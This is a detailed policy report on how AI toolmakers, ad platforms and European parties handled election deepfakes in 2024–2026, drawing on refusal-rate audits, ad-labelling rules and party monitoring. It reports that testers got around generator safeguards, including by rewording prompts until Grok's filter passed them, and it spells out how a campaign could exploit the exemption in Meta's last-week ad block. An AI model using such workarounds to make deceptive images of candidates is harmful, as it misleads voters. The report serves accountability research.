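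A generator can also have a low failure rate because its pictures are poor. DreamStudio rarely refused a request, but many of its images had errors that made them unrealistic, and the researchers did not count those as failures. With the same rules and a better image model, its failure rate would have gone up.

AlgorithmWatch, a German research and advocacy group, tested ordinary requests rather than the hostile ones CCDH had tested. From mid-March to mid-April 2024, its researchers gave Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and DALL·E four harmless prompts, such as a candidate giving a speech. They ran the prompts in English and German for every German candidate of the main democratic parties in the European election. Kayser-Bril reported in *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases* that only 40 of roughly 8,700 images, about 0.5%, could not be generated. He concluded that two of the largest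 providers were not following safeguards they had announced.

OpenAI had promised to decline requests for images of candidates, but DALL·E mostly did not. OpenAI's software rewrote the prompts before they reached the image model, replacing the name of one member of the European Parliament with "a blonde female politician". Few of the pictures resembled the real candidates (the one for Alexandra Geese showed a goose), and the politicians who saw them were relieved. OpenAI broke its promise as worded but largely achieved the promise's purpose. For little-known candidates, it is hard to tell how much the rewriting contributed to the poor likenesses, because a model trained on few photographs of someone cannot produce a good likeness even from an unaltered prompt.

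A longer audit partly resolves this for famous politicians. In *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms’ Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*, Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025) turned 200 news headlines about eight American leaders into 400 prompts. They sent every prompt to three services each week for 18 weeks, from August to the end of November 2024, or 7,200 requests per service.

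Every prompt named a politician. OpenAI blocked 17% of the prompts, and after its rewriting only 1% still contained a politician's name. In most of those, "Vance" had become another person's first name.

Stability AI blocked almost nothing until late October. Two weeks before the vote, its blocking rate jumped to about 64%, and to 96% for people on the presidential tickets. The extra blocking stopped about two weeks after the election. Stability AI never announced the change, as Princeton SPIA's *Moderating Text-to-Image Content* points out, so voters and rivals would not have known the limit existed. A test in mid-October would also have produced very different results from one in the last week of the month.

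The third service, StarryAI, blocked none of its 7,200 requests. The researchers used a modified version of Stable Diffusion XL there, a model that Stability AI had released openly. So even in the weeks around the election, when Stability AI was refusing most such requests on its own service, people could make the same pictures elsewhere with a modified version of its model.

### The companies' own figures

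In the best-known count of refusals, OpenAI estimated that ChatGPT rejected over 250,000 requests for images of Trump, Harris, Vance, Biden and Walz in the month before election day. The figure is self-reported and doesn't include how many requests got through. If 3.3% did, the failure rate CCDH measured for ChatGPT in June, users would have obtained about 8,500 images. This is only an illustration, because CCDH's researchers were trying hard to get around the safeguards and most users probably were not.

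The count does show that people wanted these pictures and that OpenAI refused to make them while at least one rival did not refuse. This makes it one of the better examples in the 2024 election of a pledge kept at some loss to the company. The loss may still have been small, because a refused request doesn't necessarily lead to a cancelled subscription, and some of the 250,000 requests must have come from the same people trying again.

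ElevenLabs reported how many voices it blocked, in the hundreds, but gave no number for the attempts it stopped.

### Whether signing predicted stricter limits

Although Midjourney did not sign the accord, it announced in March 2024, shortly after CCDH's image test, that it would block pictures of Biden and Trump. Its founder, David Holz, did not expect such measures to help for long. He said anybody scared of fake images in 2024 was "going to have a hard 2028", according to Value The Markets' *AI image-generator Midjourney blocks images of Biden and Trump as election looms*.

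The block did not stop determined users. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *AI election misinformation* (June 2024) found that Midjourney still failed in 50% of tests on Biden and Trump, and in 40% of all tests, which also covered four European leaders.

Midjourney did better against direct requests. In August, the news-rating company NewsGuard gave 20 prompts based on false news stories to three generators. *Grok AI's New Image Generator Is a Willing Misinformation Superspreader* (Brewster and Rubinson, 2024) reports that Grok produced 16 of the images, Midjourney nine and DALL·E two. Midjourney refused every prompt that named a politician, including ones about Kamala Harris and Emmanuel Macron, whom the March announcement had not covered.

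From 13 August 2024, paying users of X could generate images with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI. X had signed the accord, but xAI had not. The Independent's *X's AI tool Grok lacks effective guardrails preventing election disinformation* reported CCDH's finding that Grok rejected none of 60 prompts about the election. Grok rejected 14 of 20 prompts for hateful images until researchers reworded them. So it had some kind of filter, which its makers had apparently chosen not to apply to American candidates.

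As a signatory, X can say that it made no promise about someone else's generator, even though it sells access to that generator and hosts the results. A candidate is in a similar position when an allied outside group airs a deepfake. X also had its own rule against deceptive synthetic media, but CCDH found fake images of Trump and Harris on the platform, including one of Harris with a million views.

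| Toolmaker | Signed the accord? | Failures in the 2024 tests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | 0% on candidates in March, 3.3% in June, 10% in NewsGuard's test |
| Microsoft | Yes | 0% on candidates in March |
| ElevenLabs | Yes | 35%, but none for US and UK politicians |
| Stability AI | Yes | 30% on candidates in March, hardly any blocking until late October |
| xAI (Grok) | No, but X did | 80% in NewsGuard's test |
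| Midjourney | No | 65% on candidates in March, 50% on Biden and Trump in June, 45% in NewsGuard's test |
| StarryAI | No | Blocked nothing |
| Five other voice companies | No | 68% to 100% |

The tests used different prompts and standards, so differences of a few points mean little. But the three strictest companies had all signed the pledge, so signing does predict stricter limits to some extent.

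The accord probably did not cause these limits. OpenAI had announced its rule on candidates before the accord existed, and ElevenLabs had a reputation to repair after the robocall. Stability AI signed and then left its service open to almost any request for eight months. Companies that already meant to restrict their tools had the least reason not to sign, which is the selection problem that Downs and colleagues described for treaties. A company's own announcement of a specific limit was a better guide to what it would do than its signature. ElevenLabs, for example, named two countries and blocked the cloning of candidates' voices in both.

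### Looser rules after the election

OpenAI dropped its general refusal to depict public figures in March 2025, less than five months after the US election, when it released a much more capable image generator built into GPT-4o (OpenAI, *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card*, 2025). Adult public figures could now ask OpenAI to stop users from generating their likeness, but users could depict any who did not ask. The software developer Simon Willison wondered whether public figures would rush to opt out (Willison, in *Introducing 4o image generation*).

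For elections, letting candidates opt out of being depicted is a much weaker protection than refusing to depict any candidate. A senator has staff who will hear about the opt-out list and fill in the form, but a first-time candidate for a state legislature may learn of it only after a fake has circulated.

Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, explained that the company was moving from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" to a more precise approach aimed at real-world harm, according to the summary quoted by Willison (2025) in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*. She also argued that OpenAI should not decide who was "important enough" to deserve protection, as BGR reported. This fairness argument is reasonable, but OpenAI's earlier rule covered all real people, so it did not require anyone to judge importance either.

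The Decoder, a technology news site, suggested that competition may have influenced OpenAI, with looser rivals such as xAI "potentially pressuring the company to keep pace". That is an inference from the timing, and no published internal document or testimony supports it. Jang did not give competition as a reason, though a company would be unlikely to admit it. Other explanations are also plausible. OpenAI was trying at the time to make ChatGPT refuse less in general, including on topics that didn't involve images, and better filters may have made a blanket ban look unnecessary.

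X advertised Grok in November 2023 as willing to answer "spicy questions" that most other AI systems rejected. When the image generator came out, Musk promoted it as part of an $8 monthly subscription, according to NPR's *X's chatbot can now generate AI images* (2024). At least one company was therefore openly advertising its lack of limits, but it remains unproven that OpenAI loosened its own limits in response.

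ElevenLabs' statement for 2026, *Strengthening and protecting elections*, describes a no-go filter that covers public officials, candidates and celebrities. Users who clone a voice may also have to read out a newly generated script so that the system can compare their voice with the uploaded sample. The company has begun to add Google DeepMind's SynthID watermark to its audio. The statement does not repeat the company's ban on campaigning, though this does not establish that ElevenLabs dropped the ban.

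Strict limits on faking candidates may cost ElevenLabs less business than they would cost an image company. Its 2026 statement also announces a partnership with Brazil's Superior Electoral Court, which uses its voices to give citizens official information, and promotes a product line for governments. An electoral court is unlikely to work with a company whose software is known for faking candidates. If strict limits help ElevenLabs win such customers, it has a commercial reason to keep those limits, and its good record is weak evidence of what it would do if they drove customers away.

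xAI loosened its limits further and ran into trouble over something other than elections. Around the start of 2026 it added a feature that let users edit photographs of real people. CCDH estimated that Grok then produced three million sexualised images of women and children in a matter of days, according to AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026), and several countries banned Grok. Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations into whether the images broke local laws, The New York Times (2026) reported. Grok's permissiveness about candidates in 2024 had drawn critical reports and a letter from five state election officials, but nothing comparable to this.

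By 2026, toolmakers had better ways to enforce whatever limits they chose. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5* describes how the chatbot can refuse a request, after which a separate model checks the text and images that go into the generator and then the finished picture. It was less clear how well such systems protected candidates, since the Brennan Center was still finding flaws in October 2026, when midterm campaigns were running ads made with AI.

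## Platform rules for AI in political ads

A campaign that gets past a toolmaker's limits and makes a deepfake still has to show it to voters, and one way is to buy ads on a platform. Platforms have more control over ads than over ordinary posts because they can find out who is paying, review an ad before it runs, and reject it.

Google and Meta have required political advertisers to declare AI content since before the tech accord. TikTok refuses all political ads.

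### What advertisers have to declare

Google acted first. Its *Updates to Political content policy (September 2023)* (2023) required verified election advertisers, from mid-November, to disclose synthetic content that "inauthentically depicts real or realistic-looking people or events." At first, advertisers had to write the notice themselves. Google's *Update to our policy on Disclosure requirements for synthetic content (July 2024)* (2024) added a checkbox to the campaign settings. When an advertiser ticks it, Google labels ads in mobile feeds, ads in YouTube Shorts on phones, and in-stream ads that accompany videos. For all other formats, the advertiser must tick the box and add a disclaimer.

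Meta announced a similar rule in November 2023. According to Meta (2023), it took effect on 11 January 2024 and covered realistic content that an advertiser had created or altered "by AI or other methods". FedScoop's *Meta unveils new rules for AI-generated content in political ads* reported that edits such as cropping or sharpening an image were exempt unless they mattered to the ad's claim.

The table shows the rules in effect for the 2026 midterms, based on Google's *Political content* and Meta's *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics*.

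| | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| US ads covered | Parties, candidates, officeholders and ballot measures at federal, state or territory level | Any candidate, election or social issue |
| What to declare | Synthetic or digitally altered images, video or audio that fake realistic people or events | The same kinds of fake, if the advertiser used another company's generative AI tools |
| Exempt | Edits that don't affect the ad's claims | Fakes made without generative AI, and (under the 2023 announcement) minor edits |
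| What the viewer sees | A label on the ad in three formats, otherwise the advertiser's own disclaimer | "AI info", on the ad or in its menu |
| Stated penalty | Account suspension, after at least seven days' warning | Rejection of the ad, possible further penalties for repeat offenders |

Like the accord, neither rule covers text, so an advertiser can have a chatbot write a false claim about an opponent and declare nothing.

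Google's rule also misses many local races because its definition of a US election ad doesn't extend below state-level offices. Gueorguieva and colleagues mention a mayoral candidate in Louisiana who partly blamed a deepfake ad for his defeat. An ad about a mayor would need no declaration on Google, but Meta's definition would cover it.

Meta has narrowed the kinds of altered content that campaigns must declare. Its policy used to cover anything "digitally created or altered", but a later revision, which also announced automated detection from June 2026, replaced those words with a reference to third-party generative AI tools. In 2024, a campaign that used an ordinary photo editor to paste an opponent into a picture of a rally she never attended had to declare this to Meta. By the 2026 midterms it no longer did, though Google's rule still covers such a picture. Meta may have wanted its rule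 to match what its new detector can find, but the policy gives no reason.

Meta's restriction on its own AI tools matters less. RTTNews' *Meta to keep political advertisers away from generative AI ads tools* reported that Meta had barred political advertisers from using its generative AI ad tools, and that Google blocked a list of political keywords as prompts in its own. Political advertisers who want AI content then have to make it elsewhere, and the platform has no record of how they made it. This is largely why both companies depend on advertisers to say whether they used AI.

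TikTok's ban on political ads, which RTTNews also noted, is much easier for outsiders to check, because any political ad on TikTok is a breach. The ban also costs TikTok the money campaigns would have spent on ads there. It doesn't cover unpaid videos, for which TikTok has separate labelling rules.

X, by contrast, lifted Twitter's ban on political ads in 2023. Its tools for labelling AI content were still in development in mid-2024, so advertisers there had no obvious equivalent of Google's checkbox. According to CSMaP, the New York University archive of AI in campaigns includes a deepfake that a political action committee used in an attack ad on X.

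### One ad from upload to label

Suppose an outside group uses AI to make a video ad in which a Senate candidate promises to close a hospital, though she never made that promise. Google and Meta both require the group to disclose that it used AI.

On Google, a political advertiser first verifies its identity, then uploads the video and is supposed to tick a box if it contains altered or synthetic content. If the advertiser ticks the box and the ad runs before a YouTube video, viewers see a label. If it leaves the box empty, no label appears unless someone at Google notices the fake.

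Google promises a warning at least seven days before it suspends an account for breaking this policy, so a warning sent on 28 October 2026 could not have led to a suspension before 4 November, the day after the midterms. Google can reject the individual ad sooner, but a group that exists for one election loses little if Google suspends its account after the vote.

On Meta, a group running political ads completes an authorisation process, adds a "paid for by" notice and declares its use of AI. Since June 2026, Meta may also catch a fake that the group hasn't declared. It looks for "industry-standard signals" of third-party AI tools and adds an "AI info" label when it finds them, according to a later update to *Expanding GenAI Transparency for Meta’s Ads Products* (Pavón, 2025).

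This works only if the file still carries such a signal. A group can use a tool that attaches none, or upload a screen recording of the video without the metadata. The signal also shows only that somebody used an AI tool, not whether the candidate really made the promise, so a match doesn't prove a breach. Meta's policy provides for a label in this case, but not for automatic rejection.

Viewers may not see an ad's AI label. Under the rules Pavón described in February 2025, an ad made with Meta's own tools that included a photorealistic AI person carried its label beside the word "Sponsored". The June 2026 update puts AI labels in an "About this ad" panel, which viewers open from the three-dot menu. A month later, *Expanding AI transparency in ads* (Sharma, 2026) announced a similar Google panel, "How this ad was made", which is also behind a menu or an icon. Google still required disclosure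 in election ads, and for ads made outside its own tools, the new panel also relies on the advertiser.

Meta and Google present these panels as an easy place to find information. That may be true for someone who already suspects an ad, but a voter who believes the ad's claim that the candidate wants to close the hospital has no reason to open the menu.

Ticking Google's disclosure box has the same drawback as adding a disclaimer, because the visible label may put viewers off, while an undeclared fake will probably run without one.

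### What the audits found

The search for AI in political communications by New York University's CSMaP shows how hard it is to check the platforms' record. The researchers worked with the American Association of Political Consultants to collect examples from consultants, but received very few. They also searched Meta's and Google's ad archives by hand, yet reported a total of only 71 examples, some from outside the two archives. At least three other trackers had found fewer than 100 each. A Purdue University team had just under 500, but its count included posts by ordinary users and went back to 2017.

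These totals can't be used to calculate a disclosure rate because researchers don't know how many ads should have carried a label. They found many of their examples because the advertiser had declared them, including ads by county and state campaigns that had disclosed their use of digital tools on Meta.

Meta's US ad archive held more than 18 million entries by February 2026 (Meta, 2026), too many to search by hand for synthetic content. At ten seconds an entry, one person working full time would need about 25 years. New York University researchers suggested adding a column to the downloadable data that records whether an ad used synthetic content. This should take the platforms little extra work, since they already collect advertisers' declarations.

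The companies' main announcements also leave out how many AI ads they labelled or rejected. Meta's plan for the midterms gives figures for the influence networks it has removed (200 since 2017) and its spending on safety and security (more than $30 billion in a decade), but none for these ads. Google's July 2026 announcement has no count either.

The evidence on unpaid posts is better. Gueorguieva and colleagues took a random sample of 505 X posts by candidates' campaigns in which their detector had found an AI image. Two of the researchers checked each post's image and caption for an AI notice and found none from either the candidate or X.

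Some of these 505 images may have been real, however. The researchers tested their detector on 340 images, half of them made with AI, and it wrongly flagged about one in ten of the real ones (5.2% of all the images tested). It must have raised false alarms less often on the campaigns' X posts, where it flagged only 6.1% of all images, but false alarms could still account for a good part of the 505. Even if half were false alarms, that would leave about 250 AI images without any notice. Many of those were presumably harmless illustrations that no rule required anyone to label.

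Audits that post known AI content can measure how often platforms label it. In March 2026, Indicator published *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, for which a journalist made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of them, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram, which Meta owns, labelled 15 of 105 images. Indicator's October 2025 audit found labels on 169 of 516 posts on the same platforms.

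These were ordinary posts, and platforms may look at political ads more closely. But Meta's detector for ads also depends on industry signals. If it caught undeclared fakes as rarely as Instagram labelled these images, the chance of detection would be one in seven. In the earlier example, where a fake is worth 3 to a campaign, the penalty for a breach would have to be 21. Rejecting the ad is a far smaller penalty, since the campaign can upload another one the same day.

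The Washington Post uploaded a fake video to several platforms, and none of them preserved its C2PA metadata, according to the AI Incident Database. Only YouTube showed any sign that the video was not real, and viewers had to open the description to see it.

The Oversight Board (2026), the body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, criticised Meta for similar reasons in May 2026. To label videos, Meta relied on users' disclosures or on referrals to its policy staff. The Board called this approach "neither robust nor comprehensive enough" for the amount of AI content. The Board was also concerned about reports that Meta labelled only some of the output of its own AI tools.

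A platform can lose ad revenue by catching undeclared fakes. The Star's *Deepfake political scam ads surge on Meta platforms, watchdog says* (2025) reported that the Tech Transparency Project, a nonprofit, had identified 63 scam advertisers who had spent $49 million on Facebook and Instagram, an average of nearly $780,000 each. They promoted fake government benefits, some with deepfakes of politicians such as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders. They were not campaigns, but they were among Meta's biggest political advertisers.

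### The Connolly deepfake

In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a Facebook account called "RTÉ News AI" posted a video made to look like a bulletin from RTÉ, the national broadcaster. An AI version of the newsreader Sharon Ní Bheoláin introduced a false report that Catherine Connolly, one of the candidates, was withdrawing.

The video stayed up for almost 12 hours. Nearly 30,000 people viewed it and almost 200 shared it, according to The Irish Times' *Meta removes AI video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting presidential race* (2025). Meta removed the account on 22 October, two days before the vote, after the Irish Independent contacted the company. The account had posted several other videos about the election. GCN's *Widespread misinformation and deepfake videos spread ahead of Presidential election* (2025) reported that Google removed a YouTube account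 of the same name.

The video required almost no difficult judgement. It imitated a well-known broadcaster, made a claim that anyone could check with Connolly's campaign, and came from an account with "AI" in its name. Meta decided quickly enough once a journalist asked about it. Before that, Meta either failed to detect the video or, if users had reported it, mishandled their reports.

The rules for political ads offered no protection against the video because it was an ordinary post. By then Meta had stopped accepting political ads anywhere in the European Union, but a fake can still reach voters through unpaid posts when a platform bans political ads.

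Connolly complained to Ireland's Electoral Commission. Jane Bourke, an intellectual property lawyer, said legal action over deepfake videos would be "a challenge" under Irish law (Law Society of Ireland, *Connolly deepfake 'highlights gap in law'*, 2025). A candidate in Connolly's position depended mostly on what the platforms chose to do.

Connolly won by a wide margin, so the video did not cost her the election. In a close race, 12 hours so near the vote could have mattered more.

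### From fact-checkers to user notes

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its partnership with professional fact-checkers in the United States. It replaced them with its own version of X's Community Notes. Meta publishes a note only when contributors who usually disagree with each other agree on it.

The change also affected ads. RTTNews had reported in 2023 that Meta's advertising standards prohibited content that its fact-checking partners had debunked. With no American fact-checkers left in the programme, nobody was supplying new verdicts for enforcing that rule. Meta had exempted politicians from fact-checking since 2019, so the rule had mattered mainly for outside groups, and the change made little difference to candidates' own ads.

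User notes have an advantage on political claims because a note that people on both sides accept is harder to dismiss as partisan. But agreement takes time, which is a problem when an AI fake appears in the last days of a campaign, and the two sides may never agree on a note if they disagree about the facts.

Meta justified the change on principle. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, called his announcement "More Speech and Fewer Mistakes", and Mark Zuckerberg had defended a permissive approach to political speech for years. But principle doesn't explain why Meta acted two weeks before Donald Trump returned to office, or why it ended the programme only in the United States.

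Political pressure is a better explanation for both. Trump had threatened Zuckerberg with prison, and Republicans had long accused the fact-checkers of bias. Legal caution may have contributed to the geographical limit, because European law requires large platforms to manage risks to elections.

The case that competition drove Meta's change is weaker. X had made the same change earlier, so Meta could follow without being the first to face criticism, but there is no good evidence that people were leaving Facebook for X because of fact-checks. Cost may have played a part. CDT's *Political Advertising on Social Media in the 2024 U.S. Election* (2024) lists the tech industry's widespread layoffs among the developments that had shaped platforms' political ad policies since 2020.

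Meta's decision to end fact-checking was still causing friction in the 2026 midterm year. That August, the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin (2026) raised it in a letter to Meta about election integrity. By then, Democrats were pressing Meta to do more, while Republicans, who controlled the federal government, were pressing it to do less.

### Leaving the European Union

The EU's Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising became binding in October 2025. It requires every political ad to carry a label and a notice of who paid for it, how much, and whether it was targeted. It also restricts targeting with personal data, and fines can reach 6% of a company's yearly worldwide turnover. Google and Meta responded by ending political ads in the EU. The main exceptions are for official messages, such as information about how to vote.

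Both companies blamed legal uncertainty and the difficulty of complying. Companies often say this about regulation, but these two kept selling political ads in the United States, where the federal rules are much looser, which supports their explanation fairly well.

The regulation is also broad, covering ads designed to influence an election, voting behaviour or "a legislative or regulatory process" at every level from the EU down to local government. In the United States, Google can check an ad against a list of offices and ballot measures, but in the EU it would have to judge whether, for example, a charity's ad about farm pollution was meant to influence a town council vote.

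Google also bans political ads in Brazil, citing a 2024 resolution of the electoral court, and in Canada during federal election periods. Google and Meta both refuse ads about state and local elections in Washington State. But Meta still has rules for election ads in Brazil, so a strict law doesn't force every platform to leave. Each company weighs the income from political ads against the cost and risk of complying, and they can reach different conclusions.

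The other explanations fit less well:

- **Free speech.** A company that wanted more political speech would hardly ban all paid political speech in 27 countries.
- **Political pressure.** European lawmakers had asked for labelled ads, not for their disappearance. Washington's hostility to EU technology rules may have made the companies less willing to comply, but Google announced its decision in November 2024, before Trump took office.
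- **Competition for users.** Few people choose a social network for its political ads. Competition for advertisers should have encouraged each company to stay and take the other's business.

The joint departure was less costly than it looks because Google announced first, so Meta did not have to fear losing its political customers to YouTube. There is no sign that the companies coordinated, and the shared legal deadline is enough to explain the timing.

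The withdrawal also suggests that the voluntary AI rules place little burden on platforms. Under its own rules, a platform decides which ads to cover, relies on what the buyer declares and publishes as much data as it likes. When European law required much more, Google and Meta chose to give up the income from these ads.

### The platforms in the 2026 midterms

Meta published its midterm plan in February 2026 and added automated detection in June. Google announced its new panel in July. According to Hutchinson's *TikTok outlines US election preparations* (2026), TikTok released its statement a month before the vote and stressed the app's security and reliability.

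Meta also repeated an older, firmer promise to block new political ads in the last week of the campaign. In 2026 the block ran from 27 October to 3 November. Meta's stated reason was that opponents might not have time to contest new claims. Researchers can check this promise by searching Meta's archive for political ads that began that week. The block costs Meta revenue, because campaigns with a late message have to spend the money elsewhere.

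Meta's block on political ads exempts any ad that at least one person saw before the deadline, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta outlines political ad restrictions*. Advertisers can't edit the ad's content or targeting, but they can raise its budget, and pause or restart it. A campaign could therefore upload several deceptive ads on 26 October, let each one appear once, pause them all, and restart the most useful one on the day before the election. Meta also gives up less revenue than it would under a full block, because advertisers can keep spending on existing ads.

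The AI ads that attracted the most attention that autumn were the kind the disclosure rules are meant for. One showed a US Senate candidate laughing at cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". eNCA's *AI ad blitz distorts US midterms* (2026) described it as part of a multimillion-dollar wave of AI ads. Solender's *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (2026) mentions defaced Bibles and upscale dinners among the scenes.

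Google and Meta both require advertisers to declare ads that show a real candidate doing something that never happened. It is unclear whether these ads carried a platform label online. A reporter could check a single well-known ad by looking it up in the company's archive, and could check for Google's in-stream label by watching the ad on YouTube. Checking all the lesser-known versions would be much harder, because campaigns were producing "more versions, for more screens, at unprecedented speed" (Greenwood, 2026, *The AI Election Ad Surge*).

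Even a perfect platform label would have reached only part of the audience, because Google's and Meta's rules do not apply to ordinary television broadcasts. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite an estimate that nearly $80 million was spent on broadcasting AI ads on television in the 2026 cycle. Viewers of those broadcasts depended on the advertiser to include a disclaimer.

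## The European parties' code of conduct in 2024

If a party labels its own AI content, voters don't have to rely on a platform to detect it. In April 2024, two months before the European Parliament election of 6 to 9 June, ten European parties promised to label theirs. Several research groups then checked what parties were posting.

A European party is a federation of national parties with similar politics. The European People's Party, for example, unites centre-right parties from across the EU. These federations have budgets, staff and social media accounts, but voters in each country choose between national parties, which also run most of the campaign.

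### How the code came about

The 2024 code followed a Dutch model. Before the Netherlands' 2021 parliamentary election, Dutch parties agreed a code on the transparency of online political ads, with help from International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation in Stockholm that advises on elections. International IDEA's policy brief *Codes of Conduct on the Rise* draws on that negotiation to encourage similar codes elsewhere.

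In December 2023 the European Commission recommended that parties adopt campaign pledges, including one against deepfakes. According to International IDEA's *Driving ethical campaign standards for 2024 European elections*, its team presented the Dutch experience in February 2024 to the ten European party families and Věra Jourová, the Commission's Vice-President for Values and Transparency. IDEA then led the drafting of a code of conduct. The parties negotiated its 14 commitments and signed it in Brussels on 9 April.

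Jourová argued that, whatever the parties' views, "it is in our common interest to have the same rules" (Brussels Signal, *Left and right agree as EP election guidelines receive rare cross-party support*, 2024). That may well be true if all the parties would prefer an election without fakes, but each could still gain by being the only one to use them, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

### What the parties promised

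The main commitment on AI is clause 3b of International IDEA's *Code of Conduct for the 2024 European Parliament Elections*. In it, the parties promised to abstain from audio, images or video that "falsely or deceptively alter or fake candidates, officials or any electoral stakeholder", and to clearly label any AI-generated content they used. The clause encourages watermarks and provenance signals but does not require them.

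As written, the code is much firmer than the companies' tech accord, because the parties undertook to "abstain" from deceptive fakes rather than merely seek to deal with them. The ban also covers fakes made without AI. The code applies to paid and unpaid content, online and offline, so it covers ordinary posts and printed leaflets that the platforms' ad rules don't.

The labelling promise is broader still, since it covers harmless AI content too. A party that puts its slogan over an AI-generated sunset has to label the sunset. (Read literally, the promise might even cover a press release drafted by a chatbot, although the rest of the clause concerns audio, images and video.)

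Three other clauses deal with what happens after a breach:

- **Clause 9:** a party removes, or asks others to remove, any content placed on its behalf that violates the code, "without delay", and reports it to the platform.
- **Clause 12:** the parties promote independent observation and cooperate fully with election observers, journalists and researchers.
- **Clause 14:** they conduct a review after the election and keep discussing the code.

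No clause covers a party that refuses to remove a fake. The code is voluntary, names nobody to hear complaints and sets no penalty. The only conduct it encourages the parties to "sanction" is violence against candidates and elected representatives. The risk to a party that used fakes was bad publicity, as it was for the companies.

### Whether Identity and Democracy signed

Monitors later criticised the nationalist federation Identity and Democracy (ID), which included France's Rassemblement National and Italy's Lega, more than any other signatory. Early reports disagreed about whether ID had signed the code.

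Euractiv's *EU parties and Commission sign campaign rulebook against foreign interference, disinformation* (2024) cited sources who said that ID had joined the day before the ceremony, but the Italian news agency ANSA reported that ID had announced it would not adhere to the code. The European Commission's *Vice-President Jourová hosts signing ceremony of the Code of Conduct* (2024), published on the day of the ceremony, named nine signatories and added that ID had declared it would also join. Euronews (2024) likewise reported that ID had not signed but wanted to.

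Later on 9 April, an ID official told the German news agency dpa that the party had signed, although it had not taken full part in the ceremony. International IDEA's list of signatories includes ID, and the European Commission's *Report on the 2024 elections to the European Parliament* (2025) counts all the European parties as signatories. So ID almost certainly signed, probably a few hours after the others, and the code applied to it for the two months before the vote.

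### What the monitors found

Researchers did not need the parties' cooperation to look for AI images, because the posts were public. Three groups published counts.

The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Atlantic Council think tank in the US, examined ID's own output. Its report, *Far-right parties employed generative AI ahead of European Parliament elections* (2024), describes dozens of images made with Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, only one of which had a label. The images showed migrants "invading" the EU, tractors at farmers' protests, and EU politicians in an unflattering light.

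*Salvini and Lega's electoral campaign uses non-watermarked AI images* (Nazari and De Sessa, 2024) counts 19 posts between 22 May and 9 June in which Lega and its leader, Matteo Salvini, used apparently AI-made images without a watermark. Nazari and De Sessa, who did the count for Alliance4Europe, a group that tracks disinformation, looked for visual errors, searched for the images with Google Lens in case they were edited stock photos, and ran them through two AI detectors. Six posts were on Salvini's X account, ten on his Instagram account and three on Lega's. (The text gives his Instagram total as nine but links to ten posts.) Salvini also used one of the images in a Facebook ad, which cost at most €5,000 and reached more than three million users.

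The broadest count within one country came from AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates algorithms. In *Artificial Elections*, Romano, Schueler and colleagues (2024) searched the official accounts of 38 French parties and coalitions from 1 May to 28 June, a period covering the European election and the campaign for the first round of the legislative election that followed. Three investigators judged each suspicious image and counted a post only if three software tools supported their judgement.

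They found 51 posts containing 25 different images. Reconquête, a far-right party, published 33 of the posts, 11 on each of three platforms. Les Patriotes published nine, Rassemblement National seven, and two smaller parties one each. Neither the parties nor the platforms had labelled any of them.

| Monitor | Where it looked | What it found | Had the publisher signed the code? |
|---|---|---|---|
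| DFRLab | ID's posts since autumn 2023 | Dozens of AI images, one with a label | Yes, on 9 April 2024 |
| Alliance4Europe | Salvini and Lega, 22 May to 9 June | 19 posts, none labelled | No |
| AI Forensics | 38 French parties and coalitions, 1 May to 28 June | 51 posts, none labelled | No |

The French count is probably too low. The study used a strict test. It also covered only one account per party on each platform, so it could miss posts on party leaders' own accounts. In Italy, the same approach would have found Lega's three posts but missed Salvini's sixteen.

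Even so, AI images were a small part of the campaign. *The Generative AI Factor at the Ballot Box* (Denkovski and Alvarado Rincón, 2024), a report for the Kofi Annan Foundation and Democracy Reporting International, collected findings from researchers in eight EU countries and concluded that nobody had observed significant or widespread use. Far-right parties in France, Germany and Italy used them most consistently. In Germany, regional branches of Alternative für Deutschland (AfD) posted AI images of fictional young people explaining why they supported the party.

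### Deceptive fakes and unlabelled illustrations

Under clause 3b, a deceptive fake of a politician and an unlabelled AI-generated drawing of a tractor both breach the same promise. Most of the breaches the monitors counted were closer to unlabelled drawings than to deceptive fakes.

Some images did show real people. Rassemblement National's campaign "L'Europe sans eux" ("Europe without them") used AI pictures of President Emmanuel Macron and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen to blame them for immigration and the energy crisis. Romano and colleagues think these broke the code's ban on faking candidates and officials. Salvini posted a picture of Macron in a camouflage uniform with an EU armband. Reprenons le contrôle, a French movement that had not signed the code, showed von der Leyen wearing the EU flag as a hijab.

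These pictures probably did not deceive many people. Hardly anyone would believe that von der Leyen had worn that hijab. The picture of Macron was more believable, because he had publicly raised the possibility of sending French troops to Ukraine. The code bans content that "falsely or deceptively" alters a person, and on a strict reading any caricature does so falsely. But that reading would also ban much ordinary satire, which the parties probably did not intend.

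The other images showed invented people and scenes: a pregnant man, a soldier with a rifle in front of an EU flag, bearded men burning Dante's *Divine Comedy*. These needed a label under the second part of clause 3b. Some were arguably more misleading than the caricatures. Salvini posted the book-burning picture alongside a story about Muslim pupils who had allegedly refused to study Dante. A voter could have taken it for a news photograph. Clause 3a, which bans "fabricated" material, might also cover that picture.

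Salvatore Romano of AI Forensics said in the Irish Examiner's *How the far right is weaponising AI-generated content in Europe* that only far-right parties consistently used AI to make photorealistic pictures of events that never happened. Without a label, voters may not realise that such pictures are AI-generated.

Some of the most deceptive fakes came from people no party code could bind. Denkovski and Alvarado Rincón describe TikTok accounts that used face-swapping to invent three relatives of the French politicians Marine Le Pen and Marion Maréchal. Some of the videos gained over 600,000 views before they were deleted. The accounts' anonymous creator called them a social experiment with no political motive.

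### Which parties the code bound

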